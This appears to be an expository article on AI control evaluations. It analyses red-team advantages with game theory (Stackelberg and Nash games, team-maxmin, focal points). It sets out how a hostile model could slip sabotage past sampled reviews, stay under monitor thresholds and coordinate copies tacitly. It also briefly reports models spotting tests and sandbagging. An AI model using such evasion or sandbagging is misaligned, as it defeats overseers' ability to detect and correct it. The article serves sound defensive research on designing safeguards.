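# Red-team affordances in AI control evaluations and the cost of over-conservatism

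## What a control evaluation tests and why the red team gets advantages

AI control is the part of AI safety research that deals with models whose intentions nobody can confirm. A developer may want a capable model to do work such as writing software, but have no proof that it won't use the job to do damage. The developer therefore surrounds the model with safeguards, such as programs that read its outputs, limits on which machines it can reach, and people who review suspicious cases. A control evaluation tests whether these safeguards would prevent harm if the model were trying to cause it, though any given model may well not be.

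Google DeepMind's published safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), shows where such a test fits. The paper calls a model misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and describes two lines of defence. The first is training. People judge the model's answers, with help from other AI systems when the answers are too hard to judge unaided, and the developer uses those judgments to shape the model's behaviour. The second is a set of system-level safeguards in case the model is misaligned anyway. These follow computer security in treating the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who holds a valid pass but may be working for someone else. The company gives such an employee access only to what the job requires, keeps logs and watches for odd behaviour. According to the plan, no reliable method yet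 exists for assessing how misaligned a model is, which is a large part of why a second line seems worth having.

A control protocol is the set of safeguards under test and the rules for using them, such as which outputs go to a human reviewer and what happens when the reviewer objects. A protocol that blocked every output would be safe but useless, so researchers measure usefulness as well as safety. They measure safety under the worst-case assumption that the model is hostile, and usefulness by how much of the model's productive value remains under ordinary conditions with the safeguards in place. Shah and colleagues note that monitoring can use computing resources, add delay and complexity, and reduce privacy and availability.

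In a control evaluation, a red team plays the hostile model. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), by the 1960s the US military had a "red team" to model the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a "blue team" to represent the United States. The term then spread to cybersecurity and later to AI, where *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) says its meaning "remains fuzzy". *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) favours a broad meaning. It argues that a red team should examine a developer's processes, incentives and operating context as well as the product, and that finding clever ways to break the system is not the goal.

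In a control evaluation, the red team consists of the people or systems that play the hostile model and try to break the system being tested. The blue team consists of the people who design and run the safeguards. In the version that Shah and colleagues describe, the red team controls all the untrusted models in the scenario and can instruct them or train them further to attack. The attack aims at a harmless stand-in for real harm. With a coding assistant, the red team might have the model slip a hidden flaw into a program, while the blue team has a weaker but trusted model check the code for anything suspicious.

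### The three affordances

In a control evaluation, an affordance is an advantage in information, coordination or search that the rules give the red team. Three affordances matter most.

- **Full knowledge of the safeguards.** The red team reads the control protocol before it attacks, down to the score at which a monitor raises the alarm. A deployed model may have to guess at all of this, which can make a great difference to an attacker.
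- **A shared plan.** The red team writes one plan, and every copy of the model follows it. Copies in deployment may have no channel through which to agree on anything.
- **Unlimited search.** The red team can try strategy after strategy against the safeguards and keep the best. A deployed model gets no rehearsal, because its failures happen in front of the monitors.

("Unlimited" describes the rules. Time and money still run out.)

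How far these advantages exceed the model's own depends largely on whether the model is stateless. A stateless model carries no memory from one call (a single request and the model's response) to the next, so each copy decides alone. The copies share the same training and instructions but cannot communicate directly. A copy that wants to attack does not know whether another copy has already tried, whether that copy was caught, or how long the deployment has been running. It cannot start an attack in one call and rely on a later copy to finish it, because the later copy will not know what was done. It could leave a message, but the monitor may read it first.

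The red team, by comparison, has had weeks to plan its attacks together, knows how the control protocol and its monitoring work, and has practised against a copy of the protocol.

Whether a model is stateless depends on the deployment as well as the model. If a developer gives the model a file for its own notes, or lets copies send each other messages, the model regains some ability to remember earlier work and coordinate with its copies. The red team's advantage over the model then shrinks.

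### The upper-bound argument

Why give the red team such a head start? The usual reason is that it lets the blue team put a ceiling on the danger without knowing what the model would really do. The argument has three premises:

1. The red team can do whatever the model could do.
2. The red team finds a strategy at least as good as the model's.
3. The test resembles deployment.

It follows that the model's chance of causing harm is no higher than the red team's.

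A little notation makes the joints visible. Let *m* be the strategy the model would follow and *r* the best one the red team finds. Write T for a strategy's chance of success in the test and D for its chance in deployment. By premise 3, D(*m*) is no greater than T(*m*), at least roughly. By premise 2, T(*m*) is no greater than T(*r*). Put together:

D(*m*) ≤ T(*m*) ≤ T(*r*)

The evaluation estimates T(*r*). Premise 1 does not appear in the chain, but it makes premise 2 believable, since a red team can hardly match a strategy that the rules forbid it to use.

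The notation also shows what a false premise costs. Suppose the red team succeeds in 2% of its attempts, but the model's own strategy would have succeeded in 5% of them, and deployment adds one more percentage point because the real safeguards are a little worse than the test versions. The true risk is then 6%, three times the reported ceiling. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

Full knowledge and a shared plan both support premise 1. A model might have seen a description of its safeguards in its training data, and copies of it might arrive at the same plan without communicating. If the rules already grant the red team both advantages, the blue team doesn't have to estimate how likely either one is. Unlimited search supports premise 2. Full knowledge also supports it somewhat, because an attacker who knows where the alarms are wastes less of the search.

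None of the three supports premise 3, which depends on how closely the tasks, the safeguards and the stand-in for harm match the real ones. There is some reason to worry about this premise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. It reproduces reasoning text from OpenAI's o3 that raises the possibility that the model's task is a test.

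This is less damaging for a control evaluation than for a test of the model's character, because the red team supplies the hostile behavior instead of waiting for the model to show it. It is still a problem when the red team uses the model itself to carry out the attack. Bengio and colleagues also report experiments in which models scored lower than usual on tests of ability after learning that high scores would restrict their deployment. If the model holds back in this way during an attack, the red team can do less than the model could, and premise 1 fails along with premise 3.

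If the red team fails and the premises hold, the model would fail too. But the model might still have failed where the red team won, because the win may have depended on advantages the model wouldn't have. Each affordance is therefore a conservative assumption, one that errs towards overstating the danger. An evaluation is over-conservative when it overstates the danger so much that the added cost of safeguards outweighs the added safety. A developer may then decide that it cannot afford the safeguards and still compete.

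### Why the second premise is the weakest

Generous rules can make premise 1 true more or less by decree. Premise 2 is about ingenuity, which no rule can hand out.

Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to AI systems exceeding human-level ability, and they expect supervision to get harder as the gap between the system and its overseer widens. Their example is a person trying to judge how good one of AlphaGo's moves is in the game of Go. A red team has a similar difficulty with a model that can out-think it. Even if the rules allow the team to use any strategy, it still has to work out which one to use. With unlimited time, human testers would still search only the strategies they can think of, and the model's strategy might not be among them.

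This has already happened among humans. Shah and colleagues describe a machine-learning conference in 2018 where many papers presented defences meant to protect image classifiers from doctored pictures, even when the attacker could see the classifier's inner workings. By another conference a few months later, Athalye and colleagues had designed better attacks on seven of these defences, breaking six completely and one partially. The attackers in the earlier tests already had full knowledge of the classifier but lacked the right idea for an attack.

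One fix is to put a model of equal ability on the red team, but this works only to the extent that the model is willing to try. Another is to give the red team other advantages, such as extra information, to make up for its lack of ingenuity. Shah and colleagues suggest something similar for stress tests of alignment methods, where they would give the red team "unrealistic advantages" in the hope of facing stronger attacks than the real world will produce. The hope is reasonable, but there is no known way to calculate how much information makes up for a given lack of ingenuity, and no reason to expect the two to balance. Shah and colleagues also warn that an attack method unknown to the testers may exist, and that such tests are better at finding weaknesses than at guaranteeing that there are none.

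The premise is more likely to hold when the next model is only slightly more capable than the current one. Shah and colleagues assume that general ability will not jump far ahead while the computing power and research effort behind it grow gradually. If that is right, a red team equipped with the best current model should not be too far behind the next one. Evaluators would still need to measure the ceiling again with each new model.

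### What a control evaluation is not

Most red-teaming of AI systems concerns human misuse. The red team plays a malicious customer who tries to get dangerous help from the model, perhaps by disguising a request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces, and the model's refusals are one of the safeguards. In a control evaluation, the model is the adversary and the red team can instruct or train it not to refuse, so its refusals don't count as a safeguard.

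Shah and colleagues present the control evaluation as an extension of misuse red-teaming. They describe the upper-bound argument for misuse, which holds that if the developer's own testers cannot cause harm with the model, outsiders cannot either. They call this argument naive because a real attacker may put in far more effort than the testers did. They therefore propose giving the testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or looser alarm thresholds.

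Human criminals remember what failed, share what they learned and try again, so a misuse red team that does the same is imitating its adversary. In a control evaluation, where the adversary is a stateless model, a red team that does these things may have abilities the adversary lacks. The advantages may still be appropriate there, but the justification from misuse testing does not carry over without further evidence.

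Tests of raw ability measure whether the model could cause harm with no safeguards in place, so they involve no blue team and no protocol to defeat. If the model could not, Shah and colleagues regard that as a sufficient safety argument, though one that may soon stop applying to new models. When it doesn't apply, control evaluations test whether the model can cause harm despite the safeguards. A model may be able to write malicious code and still fail to get any of it past a competent reviewer, which a test of ability alone would not show.

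### How the rules change the result

A reported success rate is specific to the red team and the rules it worked under. Bengio and colleagues write that the red team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds, and the model's access to tools can all significantly influence what red-teaming finds. A model that can run code or search the web can do things that it couldn't do with text alone. They are describing red-teaming in general, but there is little reason to think control evaluations are different.

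Extra attack rounds can help a red team more than one might expect. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Bengio and colleagues chart developers' own figures for how often prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, succeeds within ten attempts. Success rates fell between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained relatively high. The same models would look safer if the chart showed success rates for a single attempt.

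A red team's access also affects what it finds. Shah and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which one team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and several other teams tried to identify it. The teams that succeeded relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without that data failed. If that team had been the only one, the experiment would have suggested that the model had no hidden objective. Bengio and colleagues warn that a red team that reports no risks has not shown that the risks are low, and that teams are most likely to miss flaws when they have limited access or resources. They add that researchers have questioned whether red-teaming results are reproducible.

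These are all reasons to be generous to the red team, and Shah and colleagues ask only that the designers of a control evaluation justify the affordances they give each side. A checklist in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* includes a question that favours realism instead: "Do these resources realistically mirror those of the adversary?" Past crimes offer some guide to a human adversary's resources, but for a stateless model the answer depends on how much knowledge, coordination and practice it could acquire without help.

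## Full knowledge of the safeguards

Giving the red team full knowledge of the safeguards has a long precedent in cryptography. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have assumed that the enemy knows everything about how a system works except the secret key. A control evaluation that also gives the red team the equivalent of the key will lead evaluators to reject safeguards that work.

### The enemy knows the system but not the key

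Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). The second, which became famous, is that a cipher must not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. His reason was that an army's cipher has many users, and if they all carry a secret codebook, the enemy may capture a copy in any battle.

Kerckhoffs used "secret" to mean the tables, dictionaries and machines that people use to encipher a message, not the key, which is the setting that sender and receiver agree on and can change. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) states the principle in modern terms, saying that the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys and that designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

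Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) gave the assumption a mathematical form. It defined a secrecy system as a family of ways to transform a message, one for each key, together with the probability of choosing each key. The enemy knows the family and the probabilities, but not which key the sender chose. Cryptographers shorten this to Shannon's maxim, "the enemy knows the system". Shannon called the assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and also thought it realistic in the long run, since people must expect an enemy to find out their system eventually.

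An enemy who knew both the system and the key could read the message. Shannon illustrates this with a system that has only one possible key. An enemy who knows this system has the same information as the intended receiver and can reverse the transformation. Secrecy therefore depends entirely on the enemy not knowing which of several possible keys the sender used.

One objection is that real enemies often don't know the system. Shannon counted their ignorance as part of the key. If a codebreaker can't tell which of three types of cipher the sender used, the type becomes the first part of the key, and the codebreaker assigns a probability to each. One could treat a deployed model's ignorance of its safeguards the same way, but it would make a poor key, because the blue team did not set the odds, cannot measure them, and cannot easily replace the whole protocol once a model has learned about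 it. Petitcolas draws from Kerckhoffs the general lesson that every secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, think people often forget the part of Kerckhoffs's third requirement about replacing the key. Kerckhoffs considered it essential that users could change the key at will, but he warned against relying on them to do so in the middle of a long campaign.

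### Design against random draw

Full knowledge of the safeguards should include a control protocol's design but not its random draws. The design is everything the blue team could write down beforehand, such as the monitor's instructions, the score that triggers an alarm, and the share of outputs that human reviewers will read. The random draws are chance outcomes while the protocol is running, such as *which* outputs the reviewers will read.

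Suppose reviewers read a random 10% of a model's outputs and always recognise sabotage. A red team that knows the 10% figure can slip a single bad output past them 90% of the time. If the attack needs twenty bad outputs, all twenty escape only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). If the red team also knows which outputs the reviewers will read, it can put the sabotage in the others and succeed every time.

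It would also succeed every time if the reviewers read half the outputs, or 99%, as long as some unread output could be used for the attack. A test that reveals the list therefore gives the same result for good safeguards and bad ones, so the blue team would learn nothing about how many reviewers to hire.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (2018) models an attacker who can see the defender's action as having a strategy that assigns a reply to each possible action. If the attacker cannot tell the actions apart, it has to make one choice to use against all of them, and the payoffs are the same as if both sides had moved at once.

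The blue team can withhold the choice of outputs for review from the red team only if that choice is random and the model cannot learn it beforehand. If the protocol checks every tenth output, or picks outputs by a formula that the model could work out, the choice is not random, and a red team that knows the design should also know which outputs the reviewers will read. This is like Shannon's system with a single key, where anyone who knows the system also knows the key. If the choice is random but the protocol stores it in a file that the model can open, the red team should be able to open the file too. Making the choice only after the model has submitted its output avoids this problem, at least for that output.

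Sometimes part of a draw leaks. For example, a model might notice that responses slow down when a particular monitor is running. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) shows how much a small leak can lower a defender's score and how much of that loss the defender can avoid. In the paper's example, a defender has two guards for four sites. An attack on site 1 or 2 gives the defender 1 point if the site is guarded and −2 if it isn't. An attack on site 3 or 4 gives 2 points if the site is guarded and −1 if it isn't. Without a leak, the defender does best by guarding sites 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time each and sites 3 and 4 one-third of the time each, which gives an expected score of 0.

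Suppose the attacker can see whether site 1 has a guard. If the defender always places the two guards either at sites 1 and 2 or at sites 3 and 4, the attacker can look at site 1 and work out where both guards are. The expected score falls to −4/3. The defender's best plan is to always keep one guard at site 1 and place the other at random (at site 2 with probability 5/9, and at sites 3 and 4 with probability 2/9 each). The attacker then learns nothing by looking at site 1, and the expected score is −1/3.

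An evaluator who suspects a leak of this kind should tell the red team only the fact that might leak. The blue team can then look for ways to stop one visible check from revealing the others. This may be hard to do perfectly. Xu and colleagues prove that a key step in the usual method of computing the defender's best plan is NP-hard, which means no known procedure does that step quickly in every large case.

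### Committing first and moving together

Game theorists can estimate how much an attacker gains from knowing the design of the safeguards, but not the random draws, by comparing two kinds of game. In a simultaneous game, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The standard solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies such that neither side could do better by changing only its own. In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a strategy first, and the attacker observes it and chooses the best response.

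The defender can commit to a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. The attacker then sees the probabilities but not the action. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2011), emphasise that this differs from drawing an action at random and then committing to it, which would let an observing attacker know the action. A control evaluation in which the red team sees the protocol but not the random draws is a Stackelberg game with the blue team moving first.

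Korzhyk and colleagues give a small game in which the defender does better under observation, contrary to what one might expect. In each cell below, the defender's payoff comes first and the attacker's second.

| | Attacker plays *c* | Attacker plays *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Defender plays *a* | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Defender plays *b* | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If the two sides move at the same time, the defender should play *a*, which scores one point more than *b* whatever the attacker does. The attacker can work this out and plays *c*, so the defender gets 1.

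Now let the defender commit to playing *a* half the time and *b* half the time. The attacker expects 1/2 from *c* and 1/2 from *d*. Korzhyk and colleagues follow the usual convention that an indifferent attacker picks the reply that suits the defender, which here is *d*. The defender gets 3 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 2.5. (Without the convention, the defender could play *b* very slightly more often, so that the attacker strictly prefers *d*, and get almost as much.)

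The defender gains by committing to a strategy it would not want to follow if the attacker's choice were already fixed. This works only because the attacker can see the commitment. Korzhyk and colleagues point out that, under the tie-breaking convention, the best commitment in any game is worth at least as much to the defender as any Nash equilibrium, since the defender could always commit to its Nash strategy.

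*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) gives the standard reason for supposing that attackers can observe a mixed strategy. An attacker can watch the defender over time, and the defender can build a reputation for playing certain odds. This fits a burglar who watches a building for a month, but not a stateless model, which cannot watch anything for longer than one call. If the model knows the odds, it must have found them in its training data, read them in a document it could access, or reasoned them out. Shannon's justification applies better to models, because a developer that uses similar safeguards for years should probably expect some later model to have read about them.

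### Opposed interests and the two-site example

In a zero-sum game, whatever one side gains the other side loses. Korzhyk and colleagues recall a classical result, going back to John von Neumann in 1928, that the Stackelberg and Nash solutions are the same in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many actions. Whether the attacker sees the probabilities with which the defender chooses its actions therefore makes no difference to the defender's best strategy or to how well that strategy does.

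A small invented example shows why. A defender has one guard and two sites, worth 3 and 1. The attacker chooses one site, and the defender loses the value of that site unless the guard is there.

Let *p* be the probability that the guard is at the richer site. The defender's expected loss is

- 3(1 − *p*) if the attacker goes to the richer site
- *p* if the attacker goes to the poorer one

Raising *p* makes the first loss smaller and the second larger, so the worst case is smallest when the two are equal. That happens at *p* = 3/4, where the expected loss is 3/4 at either site. An attacker gains nothing from knowing the odds, because the expected loss is the same whichever site it chooses.

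Alternatively, the guard could stay at the richer site permanently. This loses nothing to an attacker who always attacks the richer site, but it loses 1 to an informed attacker, who attacks the other site. The table also includes a third attacker, who knows where the guard is.

| Defender's expected loss | Attacker always goes to the richer site | Attacker knows the odds | Attacker knows where the guard is |
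|---|---|---|---|
| Guard always at the richer site | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Guard at the richer site with probability 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/2 |

The last column shows the average loss when a test reveals the random draw to the attacker. Under the random plan, the attacker takes the poorer site three-quarters of the time and the richer site one-quarter of the time, for an average loss of 3/2. The fixed guard now looks better than the random one, although the random one is better against an attacker who knows only the odds. A red team that sees the draws can therefore lead the blue team to choose the wrong safeguard, which is worse than only exaggerating the danger.

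The first column shows the real case against full knowledge. If the attacker always goes for the richer site, a defender who prepares for an informed attacker loses 3/4 per attack without any benefit. Suppose the defender assigns probability *u* to this naive attacker and 1 − *u* to an informed one. The fixed guard then has an expected loss of 1 − *u*, compared with 3/4 for the random plan, so even a modest chance of a naive attacker, anything above 1/4, would favour the fixed guard.

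But besides lacking information, the naive attacker fails to consider what the defender is likely to do. An attacker that does consider this will suspect that a defender with one guard will put it at the richer site, and will go to the poorer site without having seen the plan. Secrecy protects the fixed guard only from an attacker that doesn't reason this way, and a blue team would need good evidence before assuming that of a capable model.

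This reply is limited by what the attacker knows about the defender. Korzhyk and colleagues note that in a simultaneous game the attacker must know what the defender values to work out the defender's strategy, while in a Stackelberg game it can observe that strategy. They consider the simultaneous model harder to justify in practice for this reason. An AI model that knows little about the developer's priorities may guess the safeguards wrong, however well it reasons.

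### When interests are only partly opposed

A control evaluation is close to a zero-sum game because the red team's task is to cause as much of the stand-in harm as it can. The safeguards also burden the blue team, but if that burden depends only on what the blue team does, adding it to the red team's payoff does not change the red team's choices. With that addition, the game is exactly zero-sum, and the blue team's best protocol, with the burden counted, is the same whether or not the red team sees the odds.

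A deployed model may have a different goal, though. It might favor some kinds of harm over others, or prioritize avoiding detection over causing damage. Korzhyk and colleagues studied this case in security games, where an attacker chooses one target and a defender has limited resources to cover targets. If the attacked target is covered, the defender does better and the attacker does worse than if it were uncovered, but the two sides can value the targets differently.

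The result depends on which schedules the defender can use. A schedule is a set of targets that one resource covers together, such as the flights on an air marshal's tour. If every subset of a schedule is also a schedule the defender could use, then any Stackelberg strategy for the defender is also a Nash strategy. So a defender who prepares for an attacker who can see the odds that each target is covered is also playing a Nash strategy against an attacker who can't.

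The proof uses the fact that, in security games, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly those that minimize the attacker's best payoff. If a Stackelberg strategy left the attacker with more than this minimum, the defender could do better by covering all of the attacker's favourite targets more heavily while keeping them the favourites, so the original strategy couldn't have been optimal. To do this, the defender may have to drop individual targets from a schedule, so the proof needs subsets of a schedule to be allowed as well.

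Police checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport satisfy the condition because each covers one target at a time. Air marshals do not, because a marshal has to fly every flight in a tour. In a control protocol, a reviewer who can read any selection of files from a batch would satisfy it, but a monitor that must run on the whole batch or not at all would not.

Korzhyk and colleagues also show what can go wrong without the condition. In one of their games, a single guard can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. An attack on target 1 gives the defender 10 if the target is guarded and 9 if it isn't, while an attack on target 2 gives −2 or −3. The attacker has no interest in the other two targets. If the attacker can see how often each pair is guarded, the defender should divide the guard's time evenly between the pairs. This makes target 1 just attractive enough to draw the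 attack, and the defender scores 9.5 on average. If the attacker can't see how often each pair is guarded, the defender has no reason to guard targets that nobody will attack, so it always guards the first pair. The attacker then hits target 2, and the defender scores −2.

The match can also fail when the attacker can hit several targets at once, even if each resource covers a single target. In another of their games, the defender has one resource and the attacker hits two of three targets. If the most sensitive target is hit, the defender loses 11 points, or 10 if it was covered. For each of the other two, the loss is 3 points without cover and nothing with it. When the attacker can see the odds that each target is covered, the defender covers the sensitive target two-thirds of the time, just often enough that the attacker hits the other two instead, and the expected loss is 5. When the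 attacker can't see the odds, covering the sensitive target doesn't deter an attack and saves only one point, so the defender covers the other targets instead. The attacker then hits the sensitive target every time, and the expected loss rises to 12.5.

Korzhyk and colleagues tested how often the Stackelberg strategy fails to be a Nash strategy by generating 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With one attack at a time, it failed in fewer than 6% of games even when the subset condition did not hold, and the failures disappeared as the number of available schedules grew. With two or three attacks at a time, failures were common across a wide range of settings. This is a concern for applying the theory to AI, since many copies of a model may be working at once and could attack in many places.

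In both of the failed games, the defender does better when the attacker can see the odds, because safeguards can only deter an attacker who knows about them. So if a blue team expected its safeguards to deter the model, assuming that the model knows about them could make the estimate of danger too low. Control evaluations guard against this by instructing the red team to do as much damage as possible. Such a red team isn't deterred by safeguards, and for any given protocol, extra information can't reduce the most damage that an attacker could do.

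### When full knowledge is free and when it is costly

Full knowledge of the safeguards does not help a capable attacker increase the expected harm if the attacker's interests oppose the blue team's and the team uses random safeguards with well-chosen odds. The team would choose the same protocol if it believed that the attacker was uninformed. Korzhyk and colleagues also consider a game in which the attacker sees the odds with some probability. If a strategy is both a Stackelberg and a Nash strategy, it remains part of an equilibrium whatever that probability is.

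A test that gives the red team full knowledge of the safeguards understates the value of a safeguard that is fixed and works by surprise. A decoy file that looks valuable and raises an alarm when a model opens it may catch many models that don't know about it, but a red team that knows which file is the decoy will never touch it, so the test would show no benefit from the decoy. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues (2017) similarly argue that the Stackelberg approach overestimates what adversaries can observe, and they propose a game in which the defender disguises some of its resources.

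Giving the red team full knowledge also leads to overly conservative safeguards if the real attacker is not very capable, like the one who always goes to the richer site. Korzhyk and colleagues accept that real attackers may not respond optimally, and other researchers have tested this possibility with human players. A model that predicts its overseers poorly, or cannot use the odds it reads, would do less harm than the red team, so the blue team would be using resources to stop an attack that the model could not plan.

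A blue team can sometimes avoid this drawback by replacing a fixed secret with a random draw. Suppose a monitor gives each output a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and raises an alarm at 70. A red team that knows the threshold and can control the score precisely will aim for 69 and always get through. If the protocol instead draws a new threshold between 50 and 90 for each output, with every value equally likely, an attack that scores 69 sets off the alarm almost half the time. To be sure of getting through, the red team has to stay below 50, where it may not be able to do much damage. The average threshold is still 70, but honest outputs that score between 50 and 70 will now raise some false alarms, which somebody has to review. Similarly, the blue team could move a decoy at random among many plausible files, tell the red team how the system works, and keep only the decoy's current location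 secret.

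## A shared plan for copies that cannot communicate

Korzhyk and colleagues studied security games in which a single attacker may hit several targets but never has to coordinate with anyone. A developer may run many copies of a stateless model at once, and some attacks would require several copies to coordinate without communicating. The red team addresses this by writing one plan for all the copies. How much the plan helps depends on how closely the copies' actions must fit together and how often they would do so without it.

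*Multi-Agent Coordination in Adversarial Environments through Signal Mediated Strategies* (Cacciamani, Celli and colleagues, 2021) introduces the problem with the example of the card game bridge. Two defenders play against a third player, the declarer. They may agree on tactics beforehand, but once play begins they can communicate only through the cards they play, which the whole table can see.

### What a team can guarantee

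Game theorists call players who share a payoff a team. In AI control, the copies of the model would be the team, and the blue team would be their opponent. Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, introduced the team-maxmin value, the standard measure of what a team can achieve when its members cannot synchronise their actions. The members may agree on their mixed strategies in advance, but each then draws its action independently. The team-maxmin value is the highest expected payoff the team can secure if the opponent always picks the action that hurts the team most. Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games*, note that this allows for an opponent who knows the team's strategies.

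Celli and Gatti (2018), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, define two variants, in which the team has help:

- A **correlation device** draws a joint plan at random before play begins and tells each member its part. After that the members are on their own.
- A **communication device** works during play. Members report what they have observed, and the device recommends each member's next action.

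Celli and Gatti write *v*_No for the team's value without a device, and *v*_Cor and *v*_Com for its values with each of the two. A team with a communication device can do anything that it could do with a correlation device, and a team with a correlation device can do anything that it could do with neither, so

*v*_Com ≥ *v*_Cor ≥ *v*_No

A red team that gives every copy its part of a script before the test, with any random choices already made, acts as a correlation device. If it also watches the test and tells each copy what to do next, it acts as a communication device. "A shared plan" could describe either, but the two can differ greatly in how much they help the copies.

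### The price of uncorrelation

*Team-maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple matching game to show how much a team can lose when its members draw their actions independently. Every player, including the opponent, chooses one of *m* actions at the same time. The team scores 1 if all the choices match and 0 otherwise. For example, the opponent might leave one of *m* doors unlocked, and the team gets in only if every member pushes on that door.

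Two teammates each choose one of two doors, left or right. With a correlation device, the team tosses a coin beforehand and both members choose the door it indicates. The opponent can't see the coin, so the team finds the unlocked door half the time, and the team's value is 1/2.

Without the device, suppose that one teammate goes left with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*. The team's expected score is

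- *pq* if the left door is unlocked
- (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) if the right door is unlocked

The opponent will choose the smaller score. The product of the two scores is *p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 1/4 × 1/4, or 1/16, so the smaller score can't be more than 1/4. The teammates reach 1/4 if each tosses a separate coin, so the team-maxmin value is 1/4, half of what the shared coin gives.

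The gap widens quickly with more teammates and doors. If three teammates share one random draw among ten doors, they all find the unlocked door with probability 1/10, compared with 1/1,000 if they draw separately.

Basilico and colleagues call the ratio *v*_Cor/*v*_No the price of uncorrelation. If *n* is the number of players including the opponent, the matching game has *n* − 1 teammates, and the ratio is

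(1/*m*) ÷ (1/*m*^(*n*−1)) = *m*^(*n*−2)

This is 2 in the first example and 100 in the second.

No game of this size has a higher ratio, as long as all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The proof turns the team's best correlated plan into independent strategies. The first teammate plays each action as often as it would under the correlated plan. Each of the other *n* − 2 teammates chooses with equal probability among the actions that the plan ever gives it, of which there are at most *m*. For any combination of actions in the plan, the first teammate plays its part at least as often as the plan uses the whole combination, and each of the others plays its part at least 1/*m* of the time. The combination therefore comes up with at least 1/*m*^(*n*−2) of its original probability. Since no other combination can score below zero, the team keeps at least that fraction of the plan's value whatever the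 opponent does.

Because *n* is in the exponent, the number of copies matters more than the number of options. Suppose an attack works only if twenty copies all make the same two-way choice and that choice matches the opponent's. The attack would have a 1/2 chance of success if the copies shared one coin flip, but less than one chance in a million if each copy flipped its own coin. If the real copies could do no better than separate flips, a red team that used a shared flip would overstate the attack's chance of success by a factor of about 500,000.

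### Agreeing on the strategies

Even the team-maxmin value assumes some agreement, because the teammates settle on their strategies before play. Basilico and colleagues also consider players who want the same thing but have agreed on nothing beforehand. In the matching game with two doors, suppose that both teammates always go left and the opponent always unlocks the right door. The team scores 0, and neither teammate can improve the score by switching alone, because they would then be at different doors. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and the ratio of the team-maxmin value, 1/4, to its score of 0 is infinite.

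A shared plan can thus get a team out of bad equilibria like this one, and it may also give the members a common random draw. Copies of a model could conceivably escape the bad equilibria without any contact. The team-maxmin equilibrium is the best Nash equilibrium for the team, and it is unique apart from degenerate cases, so copies that each worked it out would arrive at the same strategies. Working it out is easy in the matching game, but Basilico and colleagues recall that large cases can be very hard to solve. The solution may even require irrational probabilities in a game with only two teammates.

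### Worst cases and typical games

Celli and Gatti change the matching game to show what communication during play can add. The opponent moves first, and one teammate, whom they call a spy, sees the move but can only tell the others about it. With ten actions, a spy and two other teammates, the team's values are as follows.

| What the team has | Value |
|---|---|
| A communication device | 1 |
| A correlation device | 1/10 |
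| Neither | 1/100 |

The spy is no help if everyone follows a script written in advance. The other two can agree on a door, but they have to guess which one to pick.

These games are worst cases, and the gaps are much smaller in typical games. Basilico and colleagues generated 100 random games for each of many combinations of players and actions. With two teammates, the average price of uncorrelation settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew, although the theoretical maximum for 150 actions is 150. The average rose with the number of players but stayed close to 1 even with four teammates. Celli and Gatti found a similar pattern in random games played over several moves. With three players and about 2,000 possible endings, a communication device could in theory be worth more than 45 times as much as a correlation device, but on average it was worth less than twice as much.

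These results don't show that a shared plan is usually worth little, because random games limit how much a plan can help. In a large one-shot game with payoffs spread evenly between 0 and 1, teammates who choose at random expect to score about 1/2, and no plan can score more than 1, so the ratio could hardly have gone much above 2. Such games also contain few outcomes in which one teammate's mismatched action ruins the result for the whole team, and correlation is valuable because of those outcomes. Basilico and colleagues found one class of games, modelled on firms that compete on price, in which correlation seemed to matter increasingly as the number of actions grew.

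An evaluator therefore has to work out what a particular attack requires. A shared draw adds little if any one copy could do the damage alone, since the other copies are only extra attempts. The matching game is the better model when the attack would fail if even one copy acted differently.

### Matching without an agreement

Players who have not agreed on a choice in advance can still make the same one if one option stands out to all of them. The economist Thomas Schelling drew attention to such options, known as focal points. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they name the same one. Random choices would match once in 100 tries on average. But people often say 1, 50 or 100, and if everyone chose evenly among those three, pairs would match a third of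 the time.

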